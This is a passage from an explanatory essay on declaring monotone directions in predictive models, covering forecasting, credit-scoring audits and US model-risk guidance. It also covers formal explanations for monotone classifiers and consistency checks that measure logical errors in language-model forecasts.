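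*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) applies the idea to child welfare, where social workers decide which reports to investigate. A standard model rated the cases they had screened out as riskier than the ones they had investigated or helped, because it ignored the effect of the help. A model that predicts what the risk would be without an investigation avoids this mistake.

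These forecasts need evidence on what happens under each action. Randomised trials provide it most directly, but van Geloven and colleagues note that trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Ordinary records can work if some similar people received each treatment and the records include whatever influenced the choice of treatment. In the invented pneumonia example, every patient with asthma got intensive care, so the 15% would have to come from another source of data.

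### Directions that go out of date

Using a model can change the sign of a relationship in later data. If the hospital sent its patients with asthma home, 15% of them would die, and a model trained on the new records would learn that asthma raises risk. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox. An input-level declaration therefore needs review whenever the treatment, pricing or lending policy behind the data changes.

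In time-series forecasting, a wrongly declared direction does the most damage when recent data seem to confirm it. Suppose sales have risen by 4 a year to 100, and the forecaster has declared growth. Sales then fall by 2 a year, reaching 88 after six years. Extrapolating the trend gives a forecast of 124, which is 36 too high. A damped trend with a factor of 0.8 gives 112, and a random walk gives 100. If sales had already been falling when the forecaster declared growth, the declaration would only have replaced the downward trend with a forecast equal to the latest value.

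Reviewing the codes on a schedule limits this damage, but the forecaster still has to decide how much contrary evidence is enough, which is the question Gardner raised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sales fall in one year out of five under growth forces and in four years out of five under decay forces. Before looking at recent sales, the forecaster puts the chance that growth has turned to decay at 10%. After one fall, that chance is 31%. After two in a row, it is

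(0.1 × 0.8²) / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2²) = 64%

With these numbers, Tesla's falls in 2024 and 2025 would be enough to drop a growth code but not to declare decay with confidence, so the natural replacement would be "unknown". The calculation treats the two falls as independent. If a single cause, such as a recession or a strong new rival, produced both, they are weaker evidence, and the forecaster should ask whether that cause will last.

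## Do declared directions make a predictor easier to audit?

Declared directions make a predictor easier to audit on questions about direction. A declaration states an assumption that people can dispute before anyone knows the outcome, and it gives the model a property that an outsider can test or prove. If the declarations cover every input, an auditor can work out with little computation which inputs were enough to produce a decision. But a model can satisfy every declared direction and still give an input too little weight, rely on a close substitute for it, or miss an important cause.

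Credit scoring is a useful case to follow, because lenders have to justify their models to supervisors and their decisions to applicants.

### An assumption that people can dispute

A boosted-tree model of loan defaults contains thousands of learned relationships that nobody at the lender chose. If the lender also declares directions, a reviewer can start from a short list of statements such as "more missed payments, more risk". In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev based his lists partly on patterns in the training data, and checked that the order of the numbers matched their meaning. For example, if a lender grades customers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), someone who assumes that a higher grade is better will declare the wrong sign.

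A loan officer who can't read code can still challenge a declared direction. For instance, Koklev declares that a larger credit limit raises risk, and a critic could dispute this without running the model or waiting for a default. Directions declared for a whole series can be challenged in the same way. If a forecaster codes Tesla's deliveries as "growth", others can dispute it the same day. Forecasters who use Holt's method also make an assumption about the trend, but they rarely write it down.

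The list of declared directions is less useful if the lender tried several lists and kept the one that gave the most accurate predictions. The directions then come partly from the data, and a reviewer needs to know which lists the lender dropped.

### What US bank supervisors expect

From 2011, the main US standard for bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. On 17 April 2026 these agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, which the Fed published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of the same day, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

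The new guidance describes several practices that a list of declared directions would support. Banks should document and assess a model's assumptions and the judgements behind them, compare its output with what happened, and arrange "effective challenge", which is critical review by experts with the skill, independence and standing to get the model changed.

However, the agencies don't ask for monotonicity, and the parts of their guidance on development, validation and governance don't mention it. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

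Tan describes a monotone score as a standard way to meet supervisors' expectations. That fits the new guidance better than Tan's stronger claim, made in October 2026, that SR 11-7 had turned monotonicity from a modelling preference into a governance requirement. SR 11-7 was no longer in force by then.

### Norm or hypothesis?

A lender can treat "more missed payments, more risk" as a hypothesis about borrowers that data could refute. Similarly, when a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the new US guidance advises banks to evaluate that judgement by comparing the model's results with outcomes.

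Tan treats the direction as a requirement, so a model that violates it is inadmissible however accurate it is. The constraint must therefore hold for every input, not just on average. Tan includes a component in the score only with a proof that the component never falls when a balance or other exposure rises, so the auditor has one short proof to check for each component.

A declared direction needs stronger evidence if it is treated as a norm than if it is treated as a hypothesis. Suppose an auditor raises the number of missed payments in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and the predicted risk never falls. At 95% confidence, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 0.3%, so up to 300 of 100,000 applicants could get a lower predicted risk if they had missed more payments. This is a good result for a hypothesis, but a norm needs a proof, either from the model's design or from verification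 software.

The proof also has to cover every step after the score. Tan points out that no later model can repair a violation in the score. A later step can also introduce a violation that the score did not have. If a lender feeds a monotone score into an unconstrained pricing model, the interest rate can still fall when the score gets worse.

Outcomes can't refute a norm, but they can show how much accuracy a model loses by following it. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* reports that, with all 24 inputs in the Taiwan credit data, constraining the direction of six repayment records' effects lowered test accuracy from 82.0% to 80.9%. Serena Wang and Maya Gupta, who wrote the paper, attribute the drop to chance in the test sample. A lender who holds the norm would accept the drop even if it were real.

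### Monotonicity as an ethical rule

Wang and Gupta argue that some of these norms are ethical. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it follows a rule, whatever its results, whereas most measures of fairness in machine learning compare average results across groups. Wang and Gupta propose two rules for scores used to decide who gets a benefit. The score should never penalise someone for a good attribute, and it should favour the less fortunate person when nothing else relevant differs.

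They show how easily models break the first rule. They trained models on 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from college grades and law school admission test scores. Among students with a test score of 15, the neural network rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. Boosted trees made similar errors. Such reversals can come from thin data, but also from accurate data, for instance if one large university gave all its students a 2.7. Constraining both inputs removed the reversals. All four models they compared had test accuracy between 94.8% and 95.0%, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

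The rule protects individuals but does not guarantee fair averages. Suppose a funding model favours poor schools over rich ones in each of two states, but 80% of the poor schools are in state A and 80% of the rich ones are in state B. The table gives invented funding rates.

| | Poor schools | Rich schools |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 20% | 18% |
| State B | 60% | 55% |
| Both states | 28% | 47.6% |

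Wang and Gupta prove that the rich schools' average is at most C times the poor schools' average, where C is the largest ratio between the two groups' shares in any state. Here C is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the limit is 112% and rules out nothing. The constraint can still help in practice. On 619,327 classroom projects seeking donations, it reduced the largest gap in favour of richer schools from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points, with no loss of AUC.

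### Explaining one refusal

EU data protection law requires lenders to give applicants "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated credit decisions, as Koklev notes. Declared directions make some common reasons safer to give. For example, an applicant who is told that their debts were too high will reasonably expect lower debts to help, but an unconstrained model could predict a higher risk if their debts fell. Constraining the model to the declared direction prevents this as long as the applicant's other inputs stay the same, although the applicant may still not get the loan.

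A formal explanation of a model's decision is a set of inputs whose values are enough to fix that decision, whatever the other inputs are, and that contains no unnecessary inputs. For most models, finding one takes a lot of computation, because it means ruling out exceptions across every combination of the other inputs. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) showed that if a model is monotone in every input, finding one takes only two runs of the model per input. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), the problem was already known in 2005 to be tractable for monotone models with yes-or-no inputs.

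Here is how the procedure works on an invented lender that refuses anyone with 45 points or more. The points are

10 × missed payments + 0.5 × debt as % of income + 5 × recent credit applications + 0.1 × % of credit limit used

An applicant has three missed payments, debt of 40%, three recent applications and 50% of the limit used. That gives 30 + 20 + 15 + 5 = 70 points, so the lender refuses. The auditor sets one input at a time to its safest value. If the decision stays the same, the auditor leaves the input at that value while testing the remaining ones. If the decision changes, the auditor restores the applicant's value and adds the input to the explanation.

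| Input set to zero | Points | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit used | 65 | Refuse | Not needed |
| Recent applications | 50 | Refuse | Not needed |
| Debt | 30 | Approve | Keep at 40% |
| Missed payments | 20 | Approve | Keep at 3 |

The explanation is that this lender refuses anyone with three missed payments and debt of 40%. The declared directions guarantee this, because any other applicant with those two values has at least as many applications and uses at least as much of the limit as the test case with zeros, and so scores at least 50. Without the directions, the auditor would have to try every combination of the two free inputs, which is 1,111 cases if applications run from 0 to 10 and usage from 0% to 100% in whole steps. The procedure uses only the model's decisions, so it works as well on a model made of a thousand trees as on this formula.

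In general, the auditor also runs a second copy with the free inputs set to their riskiest values, which is why each input needs two runs. In this example the second copy is unnecessary, because raising a refused applicant's risk can't lead to approval.

The explanation depends on the order in which the auditor tests the inputs. If the auditor tests debt before applications, debt drops out at exactly 45 points, and the explanation becomes three missed payments and three recent applications. Both explanations are correct, so a lender could choose the order that gives the more convenient one. An auditor should therefore ask for every correct explanation. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that listing them all can be very slow in the worst case, but they did so for every case they tested.

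A refused applicant may care more about what would reverse the decision. A similar procedure finds the smallest sets of inputs that would reverse it if changed. In the example, changing missed payments alone would be enough, as would changing debt and applications together. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so the second set is more useful advice.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their procedure with Anchor, a tool that finds approximate explanations by querying a model many times. The table shows the average number of model runs per case and how often Anchor's explanation had unreported exceptions.

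| Data | Runs, monotone procedure | Runs, Anchor | Anchor explanations with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy risk (39 cases) | 24 | 1,217 | 64% |
| Diabetes (69 cases) | 16 | 2,967 | 19% |

The explanations were about equally short, averaging one to two inputs. The data sets are small, but the number of runs follows from the proof and doesn't depend on them. Speed depends on the model. With COMET, which searches for a monotone correction at each prediction, explaining a case took about 106 seconds, almost all of it spent running the model.

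The procedure requires every input to have a direction, and in few credit models do they all have one. Koklev constrained 9 of the 23 inputs in the Taiwan data. An auditor can still apply the procedure to those 9 by holding the other 14 at the applicant's values, but the explanation then has to list all 14.

### Checking directions that nobody built in

Auditors can also run direction checks on models without constraints, including language models that make forecasts. Some directions are logically certain, such as that the number of people who have ever climbed Everest never falls, or that a candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%.

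In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used both logic and judgement to set the expected directions. They asked for forecasts of 50 quantities that could only rise or only fall, such as sports records, for five years between 2025 and 2040. They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether to grant bail, then made the records better or worse. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether a model ever rates an event as more likely than something the event implies.

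| Model | Violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Forecasts over time strongly out of order | 42% |
| GPT-4 | Forecasts over time strongly out of order | 16% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Worse criminal record reverses a bail refusal | 5% |
| o1-mini | Event likelier than its consequence, prediction-market questions | 27% |
| o1-mini | Event likelier than its consequence, news questions | 18% |

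These rates leave out small violations. Fluri and colleagues scored the order of the five forecasts from 0 (correct) to 1 (fully reversed) and counted only scores above 0.2, so swapping two neighbouring years, which scores 0.05, did not count. Paleka and colleagues counted only violations at least about as serious as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 110%. The models are also old, and results differ between tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it compared did very well where one outcome implied another.

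A newer system still makes these errors. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches on sets of nested questions. Its probabilities moved in the wrong direction by an average of 1.9 percentage points per step, counting correctly ordered steps as zero. This is the average size of the errors, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the table.

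A violation proves, years before the event, that at least one forecast is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. If a model gives 40% to a win by at least 1% and 50% to a win by at least 5%, the simplest repair moves both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the repair makes it worse. Yuan and colleagues found that moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent numbers removed all violations but cut the squared error by only 2.8%. Training a smaller language model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them cut the error by 9.3% and the ordering violations by 83%. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%.

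Passing a direction check is weak evidence of a good forecaster. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, the correlation between error on real events and violations of the implication check was 0.51 on one set of questions and 0.21 on the other. The correlations were much higher for a check on conditional probabilities, at 0.92 and 0.71. A forecaster can pass the implication check without any skill by answering 50% to every question, and a credit model can pass a direction check by giving everyone the same score.

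Improving a predictor on one consistency check may not improve it on others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues made a model more consistent on the checks they targeted, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. An auditor should therefore use some checks that the developer did not train on.

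The new US guidance excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that a bank used to score applicants. The agencies still expect banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls such tools need.

### What an auditor can still miss

The guarantee for one input holds only while the others stay fixed, but in practice inputs move together. In an invented example, a model adds 4 points of risk for each missed payment and subtracts 6 for each reminder letter. The lender declared a direction for missed payments but not for reminders. The model passes a test of that one input, because raising missed payments alone always raises the score. But the lender sends a reminder after every missed payment, so missing one lowers the customer's score by 2 points. Wang and Gupta warn that the method is fully effective only if someone identifies and constrains all the relevant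 inputs. An auditor can look for such cases by changing inputs together, in combinations that actually occur.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the size of an effect. A model that ignores an input satisfies a declaration in either direction. The constrained bladder cancer model, for example, barely used tumour stage, and a reviewer who saw only a list of passed checks would not have known this. A simple remedy is to measure how much the prediction changes when each declared input changes.

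Omitted causes are harder to detect. In the pneumonia example, the constrained model still underestimated how dangerous ordinary care would be for patients with asthma, and no test of the model alone would reveal this. The written declaration helps because a reviewer who sees that the records contradict "asthma raises risk" has a reason to ask how hospitals treated those patients.

It is less clear whether people audit better with constrained models. Wang and Gupta write that laypeople can understand the constraints fairly easily, but they base this on the examples in their paper. Marques-Silva and colleagues infer that people can interpret the explanations because they are short. In the prostate cancer study by Vallon and colleagues, clinicians noticed differences between constrained and unconstrained models, but noticing that two models differ is easier than finding a mistake in one.

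A constraint could make audits worse. Reviewers who know that a model can't reverse an obvious relationship may trust the rest of it more and check less. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it. Researchers would plant errors in several credit models, such as a reminder-letter effect or a wrongly declared direction for credit limit, and give reviewers either a constrained or an unconstrained version with the same time to examine it. They would then compare how many planted errors each group finds, counting errors that the constraint rules out separately from those it doesn't.
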